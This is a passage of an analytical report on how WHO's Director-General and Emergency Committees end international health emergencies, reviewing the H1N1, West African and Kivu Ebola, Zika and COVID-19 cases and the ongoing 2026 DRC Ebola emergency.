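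Article 12 of the IHR can be read as allowing this order or ruling it out. Under paragraph 2, if the Director-General and the affected state agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee about temporary recommendations. Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in law, follows this reading in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) and praises the declaration for its speed and "procedural grounding". But paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among what the Director-General "shall consider" in deciding whether an event is a PHEIC, which suggests that the advice should come first. The declaration is probably defensible, since both governments agreed and the committee soon did too, but the text is less clear than Khabook suggests.

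Tedros gained about two days by announcing his decision before the committee met. The first committee ever convened, for H1N1, met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Two days can matter with a virus that has no approved vaccine. But members who disagreed would have had to contradict a decision already announced, so the committee's agreement on 19 May is weaker evidence than advice given beforehand would have been.

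A Director-General would struggle to justify ending an emergency without waiting for the committee's advice. A two-day wait does very little harm when a disease is declining, and Article 12(5) lists that advice among the matters to consider.

### What studies of the committees' reasoning found

Researchers cannot attend the meetings, so they study the published statements. Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements that WHO issued on nine events between 2009 and early 2020, and recorded which of the three conditions each committee cited. They found little consistency. The Zika committee recommended a declaration in February 2016 without mentioning either international spread or the need for a coordinated response. Later that year, the yellow fever committee cited both a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration.

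The committees also treated similar facts differently. The polio committee cited the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to continue the polio emergency because the gathering could spread the virus. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in Saudi Arabia, did not count the Hajj towards the risk of international spread, and MERS was never declared a PHEIC.

Hemmat and colleagues extended the work to 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher coded the statements by hand, and the team then agreed on the main themes. They found the same inconsistency, but also found that the statements had included more explanation since COVID-19. The mpox committee in 2022 was the first to work through all three conditions openly when considering a declaration.

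The committees gave less thorough reasons for ending emergencies than for declaring them. The COVID-19 committee first referred to all three conditions at the meeting where it advised ending that emergency. Even the mpox committee, which had been thorough about the declaration, did not go through the conditions when it advised ending the emergency in May 2023. It relied on falling case numbers and on the view that mpox now needed long-term management.

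Both studies depend a good deal on interpretation. Mullen and colleagues report that the H1N1 committee considered the event extraordinary when it recommended a declaration, but Hemmat and colleagues find no explicit mention of this. They may differ because Mullen and colleagues also counted implied conditions. A committee's short statement may also leave out reasons that members discussed at length, so the studies are better evidence of poor explanation than of poor decisions.

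In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) compared the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks of May 2026. They argue that geopolitics and the likely effects on travel and trade shape decisions about international health emergencies, as well as how a disease spreads.

### Why no Director-General has ended an emergency against advice

The evidence for this is fairly good but incomplete. Dolea records that Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency and the first mpox emergency, as the committees advised. Among the 101 statements up to November 2023, Hemmat and colleagues identify only one overruling, the July 2022 declaration. Since then Tedros has followed the committees' advice to end the second mpox emergency and to continue those for polio and Ebola. He last did so for Ebola in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response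 recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

The older statements usually presented a single collective view, so a Director-General could have sided with a minority without outsiders noticing. A Director-General who wants different advice can also call another meeting instead of overruling the last one. Tedros reconvened the COVID-19 committee after one week and the mpox committee after four. He chose the timing, though in both cases the disease had spread further by then, which was a good reason to ask again.

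A committee's agreement also protects the Director-General. If an ending goes badly, it helps to be able to say that independent experts recommended it.

### Who gains from an early or a late end

An early end to an emergency can bring affected governments relief from travel bans. Within days of the May 2026 declaration, the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, although the declaration did not name South Sudan as affected. Canada suspended for 90 days the immigration documents of residents of the same three countries, according to Völkerrechtsblog. But a government that depends on foreign help may prefer the emergency to continue.

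Declaring an emergency over removes some of the pressure on donors to give, though that pressure may be weak anyway. Khabook describes continuing shortfalls in the Ebola response after the United States cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards and Germany reduced its contributions to WHO.

WHO has reasons to end emergencies late. An ongoing emergency supports its requests for money and staff, and Gostin described the Kivu declaration as the clearest possible signal that WHO needed more of both. But if emergencies never end, governments may pay less attention to the next one, which would also hurt WHO.

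Patients with the disease mostly benefit from keeping the emergency status longer, if it keeps treatment, research and vaccines moving. Travel bans can harm them by keeping out the people who would provide these things. Patients with other illnesses may be better off if the status ends earlier and doctors and money return to ordinary care.

Many people assume that a Director-General will be blamed more for ending an emergency too soon than for ending it too late, and there are good reasons to expect this. If the disease returns after the announced end, critics can point to a dated, signed decision, whereas the burden of an extra six months is spread over many countries and is hard to trace. The record on declarations also fits this expectation. International commissions strongly criticised WHO for declaring the West African Ebola emergency four months after the virus had crossed borders,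 as Mullen and colleagues recall.

H1N1 is the main counterexample, since WHO was heavily criticised for overreacting, though most of the criticism was about the decision to declare a pandemic, not the date it ended. WHO has ended only seven emergencies, and only two of the viruses involved, mpox and the species of Ebola virus that caused the West African epidemic, have since led to a second declaration. The claim is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. If it is true, it pushes Directors-General to wait longer than they should, because an early end is fairly easy to reverse. A Director-General can declare an emergency without waiting for a committee to meet, as Tedros did in May 2026.

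### Can anyone appeal?

The IHR provide no appeal against a decision to end an emergency or to keep it open. An affected state can propose an end, and any State Party can take a dispute with WHO to the World Health Assembly, but neither step suspends the decision. The 2024 amendments created a committee of States Parties to help governments carry out the rules. Its role is only to facilitate and consult, so it cannot overturn a decision.

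Patients, airlines and businesses do not have even these options. WHO is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, though people and businesses can sometimes challenge their own government's response. During COVID-19, national courts considered WHO's declaration when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate, according to Völkerrechtsblog. In 2026 Kenya's High Court suspended a plan for a quarantine facility for Americans on a Kenyan military base. National courts can strike down a travel ban or a quarantine order, but the emergency continues until the Director-General ends it.

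## How did the influenza, Ebola and Zika emergencies end?

Before Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, he and Chan had ended four others: H1N1 influenza in August 2010, West African Ebola in March 2016, Zika in November 2016 and Kivu Ebola in June 2020. Of the four, only Kivu Ebola had stopped spreading when its emergency ended. The rules contained no test for ending an emergency until 2025, and the committees gave a different kind of reason each time.

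### H1N1 influenza, August 2010

In February 2010 the H1N1 committee advised that it was too early to tell whether the pandemic had passed its peak. Some countries had been through two waves of infection and others only one. Members also did not want to undermine countries that were still fighting the disease, according to a press conference transcript from WHO (2010).

The committee waited for the southern hemisphere's winter, when influenza normally peaks there. On 10 August, with information from India, New Zealand and the Pacific islands, it unanimously advised Chan that the pandemic was over. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that members agreed they could not have judged the global situation with reasonable confidence any earlier.

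Chan set out the evidence in WHO's *H1N1 in post-pandemic period* (2010). Out-of-season outbreaks had stopped in both hemispheres, and other outbreaks were about as intense as those in an ordinary influenza season. H1N1 no longer crowded out other influenza viruses. In some areas 20–40% of people had caught it and gained some immunity, and vaccination had protected others.

New Zealand was still having a significant outbreak that day. Chan expected the virus to circulate for years and keep causing serious illness in younger people. She also credited "pure good luck". The virus had not become more lethal or widely resistant to oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, and the vaccine had matched it well.

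Her statement was about the pandemic and did not mention the PHEIC or the three conditions in Article 1, so the public had to infer that H1N1 was no longer extraordinary because it now behaved like seasonal influenza.

The announcement changed little in countries that had already wound down their responses. WHO stopped posting H1N1 updates among its outbreak notices and moved to routine influenza reports every two weeks, according to *Disease Outbreak News* (2010). The virus became one of the seasonal strains, as Chan had predicted.

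### How the 42-day Ebola countdown works

An Ebola outbreak can reach zero cases, which influenza never did. Health authorities wait 42 days after the last patient has tested negative for a second time before declaring it over, as Ibrahima Socé Fall of WHO explained in ContagionLive's *New DRC Ebola Case, Outbreak Still Considered a PHEIC* (2020). Symptoms appear at most 21 days after infection, so anyone who caught the virus from the last patient should fall ill in the first 21 days. If that person's illness went unnoticed and they infected someone else, the next case should usually appear during the second 21 days.

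Kenya began its countdown to declaring its Ebola outbreak over on 12 November 2026, the day after its last patient went home. According to allAfrica's *Kenya Begins Countdown Towards End of Ebola After Last Patient Discharged* (2026), Kenya will declare itself free of Ebola on 23 December if no new case appears. Its chances look good. Addamah (2026) reported in *Kenya Launches 42-Day Countdown to Declare End of Ebola Outbreak* that all nine cases belonged to a single cluster and that all 135 known contacts had finished their monitoring.

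The countdown does not protect against infection from survivors who still carry the virus. Ebola can remain in semen long after a man has recovered. The amount usually falls fairly quickly, but the virus has lasted as long as 15 months in a few men, and WHO officials estimated that 1–2% of male survivors were still shedding it after a year. Both figures come from *WHO declares end to Ebola public health emergency*, a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. WHO's *Meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* records that WHO marked the end of a flare-up in Sierra Leone on 17 March 2016, after 42 days without a case. Guinea reported a new cluster the same day.

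The countdown also depends on health workers finding new cases. In Beni, a city in the eastern DRC, four people tested positive for Ebola in one week of April 2020. Three were already listed as contacts, but response teams had not followed any of them regularly because of insecurity and local mistrust, according to a WHO update reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Ebola* (2020). Going 42 days without a reported case is therefore weaker evidence that an outbreak has ended in a place like Beni than in Kenya.

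A completed countdown ends the outbreak in one country but has no legal effect on a PHEIC. Guinea finished its first 42 days in late December 2015, yet Chan kept the West African emergency open for another three months. A government can still benefit from ending its own outbreak. When Kenya began its countdown, it asked other countries to review their travel and visa restrictions. It also refused to issue "Ebola-free" certificates to travellers, arguing that the IHR provide no basis for them.

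### West African Ebola, March 2016

The West African Ebola epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300 (Branswell, 2016, *The Ebola public health emergency is over, WHO declares*). By the committee's ninth meeting, on 29 March 2016, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all stopped their original chains of transmission. Each had completed the 42-day observation period and another 90 days of enhanced surveillance, which Guinea had finished only two days earlier.

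But twelve new clusters of Ebola had appeared as the virus cleared from survivors, according to the committee's statement, reposted by the University of Toledo as *WHO announces the end of the Ebola public health emergency* (2016). Health workers had stopped eleven of them within two generations of cases. The twelfth, in Guinea, was still active, with five confirmed and three probable cases. Teams there had traced nearly 1,000 contacts, 142 of them at high risk, Chan told reporters in remarks published by WHO (2016).

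The committee advised ending the emergency anyway. It judged that Ebola in West Africa was no longer extraordinary, that the risk of international spread was low, and that the three countries could respond quickly to new cases. These grounds roughly follow the three conditions in Article 1, except that the third concerns the countries' own capacity instead of the need for a coordinated international response.

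Part of that capacity came from abroad, though. More than 1,000 people were still working on the response in West Africa, according to CIDRAP, and the committee urged donors to keep paying for laboratories, surveillance and vaccination. Arguably, the condition about a coordinated response was still met. The case for ending the emergency rested more on the eleven clusters that health workers had already contained.

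Chan also ended the temporary recommendations and called on countries to lift any travel and trade restrictions immediately. Zika had become an emergency eight weeks earlier, but Robert Steffen, the committee's vice-chair, denied that this had determined the Ebola decision, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported.

Within days the Guinean cluster reached Liberia, where three people fell ill. Both countries had contained it by June. Guinea had another outbreak in 2021, which health workers also contained. Genetic sequencing suggested that the virus had persisted in a survivor for about five years. The committee had expected further small clusters and judged that the region could contain them, and so far it has been right.

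### Kivu Ebola, June 2020

Tedros was more cautious in the eastern DRC. In February 2020 he kept the Kivu emergency open although the country had reported only three cases in a week, all within two health districts. According to Health Policy Watch, he argued that even one case in such an unstable area could lead to a much larger epidemic.

CIDRAP's *News Scan for Apr 14, 2020* (2020) reported that 52 days had passed without a new infection by 10 April. The 42-day countdown was still running because it had started only when the last known patient recovered. The DRC was due to declare the end of the outbreak three days later, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The Emergency Committee met on 10 April, and minutes after the meeting, news came of a confirmed case in Beni, according to a WHO release reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy.

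The committee met again on 14 April, when there were three new cases. UrduPoint's *WHO Maintains Health Emergency In DR Congo After New Ebola Cases Surface* (2020) reported that the committee considered the risk of international spread low but still advised continuing the emergency.

This is hard to reconcile with the decision on West Africa, where a low risk of spread was one of the grounds for ending the emergency while eight people in Guinea had confirmed or probable Ebola. Security may explain the difference, though the number of cases does not. Health workers in Guinea were tracing hundreds of contacts, while teams in Beni could not reliably reach people they already knew about. The committee also followed the text of the IHR more closely in 2020 than in 2016, since Article 1 requires a risk to other states but does not say how large it must be.

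The last confirmed case came on 27 April, and the new countdown began in mid-May. WHO recorded that the DRC's health minister declared the outbreak over on 25 June. At its eighth meeting the next day, the committee agreed that the situation was no longer a PHEIC, and Tedros ended the emergency. The epidemic had caused 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths, and health workers had vaccinated more than 303,000 people, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy.

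In West Africa, the emergency ended after 90 days of extra surveillance. In Kivu, this period came after the emergency ended, and the committee asked donors to fund a 90-day national response plan. Tedros also issued new temporary recommendations to guard against a recurrence. The West African committee's decision to wait 90 days beyond the countdown was therefore optional.

The DRC had six more Ebola outbreaks before the current one, and none became a PHEIC. The first had already begun in Équateur, in the north-west of the country, when Tedros ended the Kivu emergency. Ebola also returned to North Kivu in February 2021. Investigators linked that outbreak, which caused only 12 cases, to a survivor of the earlier epidemic.

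### Zika, November 2016

Zika is usually a mild infection, but Chan declared an emergency in February 2016 because doctors in Brazil had reported an extraordinary cluster of microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads, and other neurological disorders. French Polynesia had seen a similar cluster earlier. Zika was the suspected cause, but nobody had shown this, and the committee wanted urgent, coordinated research.

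By the committee's fifth meeting, on 18 November 2016, researchers had demonstrated the link between Zika and microcephaly. Members heard about the virus's geographic spread, its sexual transmission and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Brazil, Thailand and the United States reported on their cases. The committee concluded that Zika remained "a significant enduring public health challenge" but was no longer a PHEIC, and recommended a long-term programme with its own resources, according to WHO's *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016). Chan ended the emergency that day. She reissued the temporary recommendations so that WHO could build them into the programme.

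The harm was continuing. The virus had reached 73 countries, according to Rappler. WHO's *Zika situation report* (2016) shows that Argentina and Guadeloupe had reported birth defects potentially linked to Zika for the first time that week. Thoet (2016), in *No longer an emergency, Zika virus is a long-term problem, says WHO*, reported nearly 2,100 cases in Brazil, which must refer to birth defects, since infections were far more common. Investigators still could not explain why north-eastern Brazil had so many of these cases.

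The decision makes sense if "extraordinary" means unexpected. In February the birth defects were a mystery. By November, Peter Salama, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, could say that health officials should expect more of them in more countries, as CIDRAP's *WHO scales back Zika public health emergency* reported. But what had been learned since February also made the danger to other countries more certain than it had been when Chan declared the emergency, and the need for international research remained. The emergency seems to have ended only because the event was no longer "extraordinary", which was enough under Article 1.

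Gostin, the legal scholar, called this a legal technicality in an article republished by Fox News. He pointed out that the southern summer, the peak season for mosquitoes, was about to begin in countries that were often poor and badly prepared. No vaccine was close. He thought politicians would treat the announcement as permission to spend the money elsewhere, whatever WHO said about its own commitment. He also accused WHO of inconsistency, because polio was still an emergency despite few cases and MERS had never been declared one.

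Gostin accepted that "as a technical matter" Zika was no longer spreading at the level usual for a PHEIC, according to the O'Neill Institute (2016), his research centre at Georgetown University. But he argued that the Director-General had considerable discretion and should have used it to keep the emergency open. He was probably right about the discretion under the rules of the time. Under the current wording, a Director-General who agreed that an event no longer met the definition would find it much harder to keep the emergency open.

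West Hawaii Today (2016) reported that other experts feared the announcement would slow the response and lead people at risk to think they were safe. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US government's infectious disease institute, was among the critics, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

WHO replied that it was not downgrading Zika. "Zika is here to stay and the WHO response is here to stay," Salama said. David Heymann, who chaired the committee, admitted that members had worried about the signal they would send, but argued that a permanent programme raised Zika's standing within WHO. He added that governments could keep their own emergency declarations in place. Brazil did so the same day, and Heymann called that appropriate.

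Zika did not resurge that summer. Brazil reported about 95% fewer cases in early 2017 than a year earlier and ended its national emergency in May. Gostin's worry about the timing therefore proved unfounded, although WHO had not based its decision on a forecast that cases would fall so sharply. His worry about funding is harder to assess. On the day WHO ended the emergency, the British government announced about $150 million for 26 vaccine projects, six of them for Zika, but it must have planned this well beforehand. A fall in funding after 2016 would not settle the question either, because cases were falling too.

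### The Ebola emergency still open in the DRC

The Ebola emergency that Tedros declared in May 2026, before the committee had met, is far from over. The committee reviewed it on 19 May, 18 August and 17 November, and each time advised that it was a PHEIC. In August members called the epidemic's rapid growth and geographic spread a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO.

On 18 November Tedros again followed the committee's advice and kept the emergency open. WHO has published newer figures since:

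| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths among them | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 61 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

The DRC confirmed about 68 cases a day between the first two dates and about 62 a day between the last two. The epidemic may have stopped accelerating, but it is not yet shrinking much. According to WHO, the number of health zones with active transmission fell from 48 to 44 in the second half of November.

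The true numbers are probably higher. Health workers have been following up 79–84% of contacts each week, below the target of 95%, and the rate is lowest in North Kivu. According to WHO (2026), 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres. Many of those people may have infected relatives or neighbours before anyone knew they had Ebola. A countdown in these areas would have the same weakness as the one in Beni in 2020.

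The updated recommendations of 25 November include more intensive work in the parts of the DRC where cases are appearing or increasing, and targeted checks on travellers who may have been exposed. The committee also wanted faster trials of vaccines and treatments, and fewer infections in health facilities, where unsafe injections cause some cases. Xinhua reported that insecurity remains a major obstacle.

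Meanwhile, the outbreak is ending in some places. Kenya and Nigeria have begun their countdowns, and by mid-November, two of the eight affected provinces in the DRC, South Kivu and Sud-Ubangi, had gone more than 42 days without a case. But the PHEIC is not much closer to ending, because Ituri and North Kivu still account for over 90% of new cases.

Even if the DRC's last patient had tested negative on 5 December 2026, the countdown would run until 16 January 2027. Another 90 days of surveillance, as in West Africa, would extend it to mid-April. With 44 health zones still active, neither date is realistic. The emergency could well outlast its temporary recommendations, which probably cannot continue under the IHR beyond the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

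## Was the COVID-19 emergency ended at the right time?

Nobody expected COVID-19 to reach zero cases, so the emergency could not end with a countdown like the one for Ebola, and someone had to pick a date. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* to WHO's decision that this "was always going to be a partly subjective decision". The Emergency Committee began discussing how to end the emergency in January 2022 and advised ending it on 4 May 2023. By then some experts thought the end was long overdue, while others thought WHO was giving up.

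### Sixteen months of discussion

At the press conference of 5 May 2023, Didier Houssin, the French doctor who chaired the committee, traced the idea to its tenth meeting, in January 2022. He said members had told WHO to prepare for the day when COVID-19 would lose its emergency status, and to work out the criteria, precautions and public messages (WHO, 2023). The Omicron variant was then causing the largest wave of infections so far, and members unanimously advised continuing the emergency, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022).

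The Japan Times (2022) reported that by March, experts at WHO were discussing which conditions would signal the end of the emergency. The full title of WHO's next plan, the *Strategic Preparedness, Readiness and Response Plan* (2022) on ReliefWeb, included the goal of ending the global emergency that year.

The committee met three more times that year and each time advised against ending the emergency. In April, reported deaths were at their lowest for two years, according to PAHO's *Statement on the eleventh meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). Members still agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue, mainly because the virus was evolving unpredictably and had not settled into a stable pattern in people and animals.

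In July 2022, cases had risen by 30% in two weeks, but severe illness and deaths no longer rose in step with them because so many people had some immunity. PAHO's *Statement on the twelfth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) gives four reasons for continuing the emergency anyway. Cases were growing, and the virus was changing while countries tested and sequenced less. Governments were also not using protective measures in proportion to the spread of the disease, and politicians and the public saw less danger than scientists did.

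The complaints about governments are weak grounds for keeping the emergency in place, since the status could not make anyone follow WHO's advice. At most, the complaints suggested that the world still needed a coordinated response, which is only one of the three conditions for an emergency.

By October, countries were reporting fewer than 10,000 deaths a week, down from more than 70,000 at the peak of the Omicron wave, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Experts Confer on Possible End to COVID International Health Emergency*. The committee again advised continuing the emergency. In the statement published by PAHO (2022), members argued that deaths were still high compared with other respiratory viruses, that nobody could predict the next variant, and that access to vaccines and treatments remained unequal. They also wanted to see what happened over the northern winter, much as the H1N1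 committee had waited for the southern winter in 2010.

### Criteria without numbers

The October statement contains the nearest thing to published exit criteria. The committee listed five aims and expected that "meaningful progress" on them would make it possible to end the emergency at a later meeting:

- countries could detect a dangerous change in the virus or its spread;
- they could quickly bring back protective measures;
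- vaccination protected people effectively and fairly around the world;
- work continued on fairer access to affordable treatments;
- governments kept building a system to prepare for future pandemics.

None of these had a number attached. WHO had numerical vaccination targets, such as covering 70% of every country's population by July 2022, but the committee did not make the end of the emergency depend on them. In December, Tedros said that members would discuss the criteria for ending it at their January meeting, according to Ravelo (2022), in *DevExplains*. The statement from that meeting did not list any criteria. In May, Houssin told reporters that "the main criteria for such a transition are now met". He cited lower mortality, greater immunity and better access to tests, vaccines and treatment, but gave no figures.

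The absence of a numerical threshold seems to have confused at least one specialist. Tom Solomon, director of the Pandemic Institute in Liverpool, welcomed the decision, saying that cases and deaths had "dropped below the threshold", but none of the committee's statements from April 2022 to May 2023 sets one.

In May 2023, the world had a mixed record on the October list. Countries' reporting to WHO had got worse, which made a dangerous change harder to detect. Tedros told the committee that access to life-saving products was still inequitable, and governments were still negotiating a pandemic agreement. Someone who treated the five aims as a strict test could have argued for continuing the emergency, but the committee seems to have treated them as general goals.

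The Emergency Committee was stricter about three tasks it gave WHO in January 2023. It asked WHO to propose ways to keep attention on COVID-19 after the emergency, to assess whether ending the emergency would disrupt the authorisation of vaccines, tests and treatments, and to merge COVID-19 surveillance with the global influenza network faster. WHO reported on all three at the May meeting.

A fixed threshold would not necessarily have produced a better decision. If WHO had promised to end the emergency once reported deaths fell below 10,000 a week, it would have had to do so in October 2022. Three months later, deaths were about four times as high. A threshold would also have depended on death counts that grew less reliable as countries tested less. But published criteria would have let outsiders check the committee's reasoning. These aims were so loose that almost any decision between October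 and May could have been presented as consistent with them.

### What changed between January and May 2023

Tedros said in September 2022 that the end of the pandemic was in sight. In December, after mass protests, the Chinese government began to dismantle its zero-COVID policy. The population had little immunity from earlier infection, and a wave of infections followed that winter. Marion Koopmans, a Dutch virologist on the committee, had called the coming wave "a wild card" in Reuters' *Potential China wave is 'wild card' for ending COVID emergency* (2022).

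The January figures below come mainly from PAHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2023), and the May figures from WHO's statement (2023) and Tedros's remarks the next day.

| | 27 January 2023 | 4 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | Almost 40,000 in the latest week; over 170,000 in eight weeks | About 3,400 in the latest week |
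| Hospitals | Many under strain, also from influenza and another respiratory virus, RSV | Admissions and intensive care cases falling |
| Immunity | Higher levels "may limit" illness and death | "High" across the world's population |
| Over-60s with a first course of vaccine | 81% | 82% |
| Vaccine doses given so far | 13.1 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Surveillance | Declining | Declining further |
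| China | Large wave; over half of the latest week's deaths | Not mentioned |
| WHO's rating of global risk | High | High |
| Advice | Continue | End |

The weekly death figure for May is calculated from Tedros's remark that COVID-19 had killed someone every three minutes. It is more than 90% below the January figure.

Vaccination explains little of the change, since the number of doses given rose by less than 2%. The largest new source of immunity was probably infection in China, which killed many people. The danger from new variants remained, although those in circulation did not seem to cause more severe illness.

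Houssin confirmed that the committee had considered ending the emergency in January but decided against it because the situation in China was "clearly new and difficult". According to Health Policy Watch, infections there had peaked in mid-December and had been declining for a month when the committee met. But deaths follow infections by several weeks, and outsiders had little reliable information about China. Waiting another three months seems reasonable, especially as reported deaths had been climbing since early December.

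In January members had also discussed keeping the world's attention on COVID-19. In May they returned to the legal conditions, but their statement gives a clear finding on only the first: COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". Hemmat and colleagues date the committee's first mention of all three conditions to this meeting, but the statements of January and April 2022 had already named all three in a single sentence.

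Clare Wenham, a global health scholar, applied all three conditions for an emergency to COVID-19 in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023). She agreed that the disease was no longer unusual. It could still cross borders, but she doubted that this mattered for a virus already present in every country. She found the condition on international coordination the hardest to judge, because she thought governments had arguably never coordinated much. Her answers support the committee's choice to base its decision on the first condition.

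The advice was not quite unanimous. Houssin said that two or three members had been "a bit hesitant" but had joined the consensus.

### The case that it came too late

Salvador Peiró, a Spanish epidemiologist, said that in terms of transmission, ending the emergency "could have been done long ago". The German virologist Christian Drosten had said in December 2022 that the pandemic was over, according to DW's *WHO discusses end of COVID-19 emergency status* (2023). At the press conference in May 2023, Donato Mancini of the *Financial Times* asked what WHO would say to people who thought it had waited too long, given that some countries had stopped treating COVID-19 as an emergency well before then.

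Evidence from 2022 gives this view some support. Deaths were at a two-year low in April, and by July illness no longer rose in step with infections. In October the committee noted that many national policies reflected a belief that the emergency might be over. If "extraordinary" means unexpected, it is doubtful that the word still described a virus that had circulated everywhere for nearly three years.

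Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, observed that a PHEIC has less impact if PHEICs never end. Gostin, who had opposed ending the Zika emergency in 2016, wrote on the eve of the COVID-19 decision that "All emergencies must end", according to Fletcher (2023), in *BREAKING! WHO Declares End to COVID-19 Global Health Emergency*. He cited the heavy political and social harm of a permanent state of emergency. Houssin likewise said PHEIC status suited sudden events, not chronic ones. By then, the committee's temporary recommendations had lasted almost two years beyond the IHR's two-Assembly limit.

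The Geneva Observer's *WHO's conundrum* suggested that the all-or-nothing status had pushed members towards the safe choice of keeping the emergency in place in January. Gostin had complained a month earlier that nobody puts political pressure on WHO to end an emergency.

Peiró thought there was also a good reason for the delay. Many countries relied on vaccines that WHO had approved through its Emergency Use Listing, a faster procedure for products that do not yet have full approval. If the listings had lapsed when the emergency ended, vaccine supply could have been disrupted. Pedro Gullón, another Spanish epidemiologist, suspected that WHO had waited partly because prices in some vaccine and medicine contracts depended on the emergency.

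The problem with the listings turned out to be small. WHO's staff told the committee in May that Tedros would continue the procedure, so products already on the list would stay available. Members had raised the need for precautions in January 2022 and requested a more general review of the consequences in October 2022, but they did not ask for this assessment until January 2023. If they had asked sooner, WHO could have removed one obstacle well before the wave in China. This delay is probably the most convincing criticism of the timing, though it concerns preparation more than the committee's judgement of the disease.

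Houssin replied to Mancini that the committee had needed time to find a secure way to end the emergency, since the IHR were "not a very simple text". Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, denied that WHO had been late, saying it had been "transitioning since the first day of this pandemic". His reply did not answer the question, which was about the date of a legal decision.

### The case that it came too early

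Few experts said outright that WHO should have waited longer, though Benjamin Neuman, a virologist at Texas A&M University, came close. He called the announcement "more a white flag than a cause for celebration" and thought it reflected politics more than medicine. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, also saw politics and "gut instinct" in it, and said WHO was following what most nations had already done.

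Others focused on the harm that would continue. Stephen Griffin, a virologist at the University of Leeds, feared that governments and the public would become complacent. He argued that "living with" the virus was easier for rich countries, which had bought the best vaccines, than for countries that had yet to finish a first round of vaccination. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, pointed to the roughly 1.7 million people in the United Kingdom with long COVID, the lasting symptoms that can follow an infection. She also said that thousands of people were dying in the UK each week, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3,400 deaths reported worldwide.

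In poorer countries, people worried that money and attention would disappear. Fifa Rahman, a consultant on global health, told Okoth that work to bring self-tests into ordinary clinics might stall if governments stopped treating COVID-19 as a priority. By late 2022, only one in five people in low-income countries had been vaccinated, according to Ravelo.

Most of these arguments show that COVID-19 was still serious, which Tedros and the committee accepted, but not that it was still extraordinary. House compared it with malaria and tuberculosis, which have never been PHEICs. Access to vaccines had also remained unequal throughout the three years of the emergency. Githinji Gitahi, the head of the charity Amref Health Africa, recalled that Africa "did not get vaccines at all" when the emergency was at its height.

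The decline in testing is a better argument because it weakens the evidence for ending the emergency. In January, the committee had asked for better reporting of hospital admissions and deaths so that it could judge the effect on health systems. Reporting had worsened by May, but members still relied on the downward trend in those figures. Missing reports could have exaggerated the decline. They are unlikely to account for a drop of more than 90% in three months, especially since the January peak was also undercounted, but the true size of the fall is uncertain.

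### What happened afterwards

Houssin compared the change of status to a hermit crab's dangerous move between shells. He said the committee had weighed four risks: a more harmful variant might appear, the public and governments might relax too much, legal changes might interrupt access to vaccines, and decision-makers might face a gap in expert advice.

The harmful variant has not appeared so far. The variants that spread most widely over the next two years, such as JN.1 in the winter of 2023–24, descended from Omicron, and none caused noticeably more severe illness. Tedros had promised to convene a new committee if COVID-19 endangered the world again. No new committee appears to have met, and he has not declared a second COVID-19 emergency.

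People continued to die of COVID-19, but in smaller numbers. In England, 344 deaths were registered in the second-to-last week of October 2023, according to *Compliance with COVID-19 government guidance and rules by disabled people*. In January 2024 Tedros told reporters that countries had recorded almost 10,000 deaths in December, or about 2,300 a week. Even in the middle of a winter wave, this was below the level when he ended the emergency.

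The comparison is rough because the data had become sparse. Tedros said in the same remarks that hospital admissions had risen by 42% in a month, but fewer than 50 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas, were still reporting them. Deaths in much of Africa and Asia hardly appear in these totals.

Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict, does not depend on testing for COVID-19. But measuring it requires complete death records, which many countries lack, and it does not separate COVID-19 deaths from other deaths. In the United States, which has good records, COVID-19 fell from the fourth leading cause of death in 2022 to the tenth in 2023. By 2024, the overall age-adjusted death rate was within about 1% of its 2019 level, so little excess mortality was left there.

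Access to vaccines continued after the emergency ended. WHO kept the emergency listings, and COVAX, which supplied poorer countries, delivered doses until the end of 2023. There was no gap in advice either, because temporary recommendations continued until standing ones replaced them in August 2023. It is harder to say whether people relaxed too much, because most had already relaxed before the emergency ended. In January, while it was still in force, the committee reported that the use of masks and distancing had fallen drastically.

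On this evidence, May 2023 was not too early to end the emergency. It is less clear whether October 2022 would have been too early. Ending it then would have been legally defensible, but within three months WHO would have faced almost 40,000 reported deaths a week and demands to declare a new emergency. But keeping the existing emergency in place did not prevent those deaths. The Chinese government dropped its restrictions while the emergency was still in effect, although some experts had expected it to wait for WHO to end it. There is little sign that the extra seven months protected patients, though they did spare WHO embarrassment.

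### Did the date matter?

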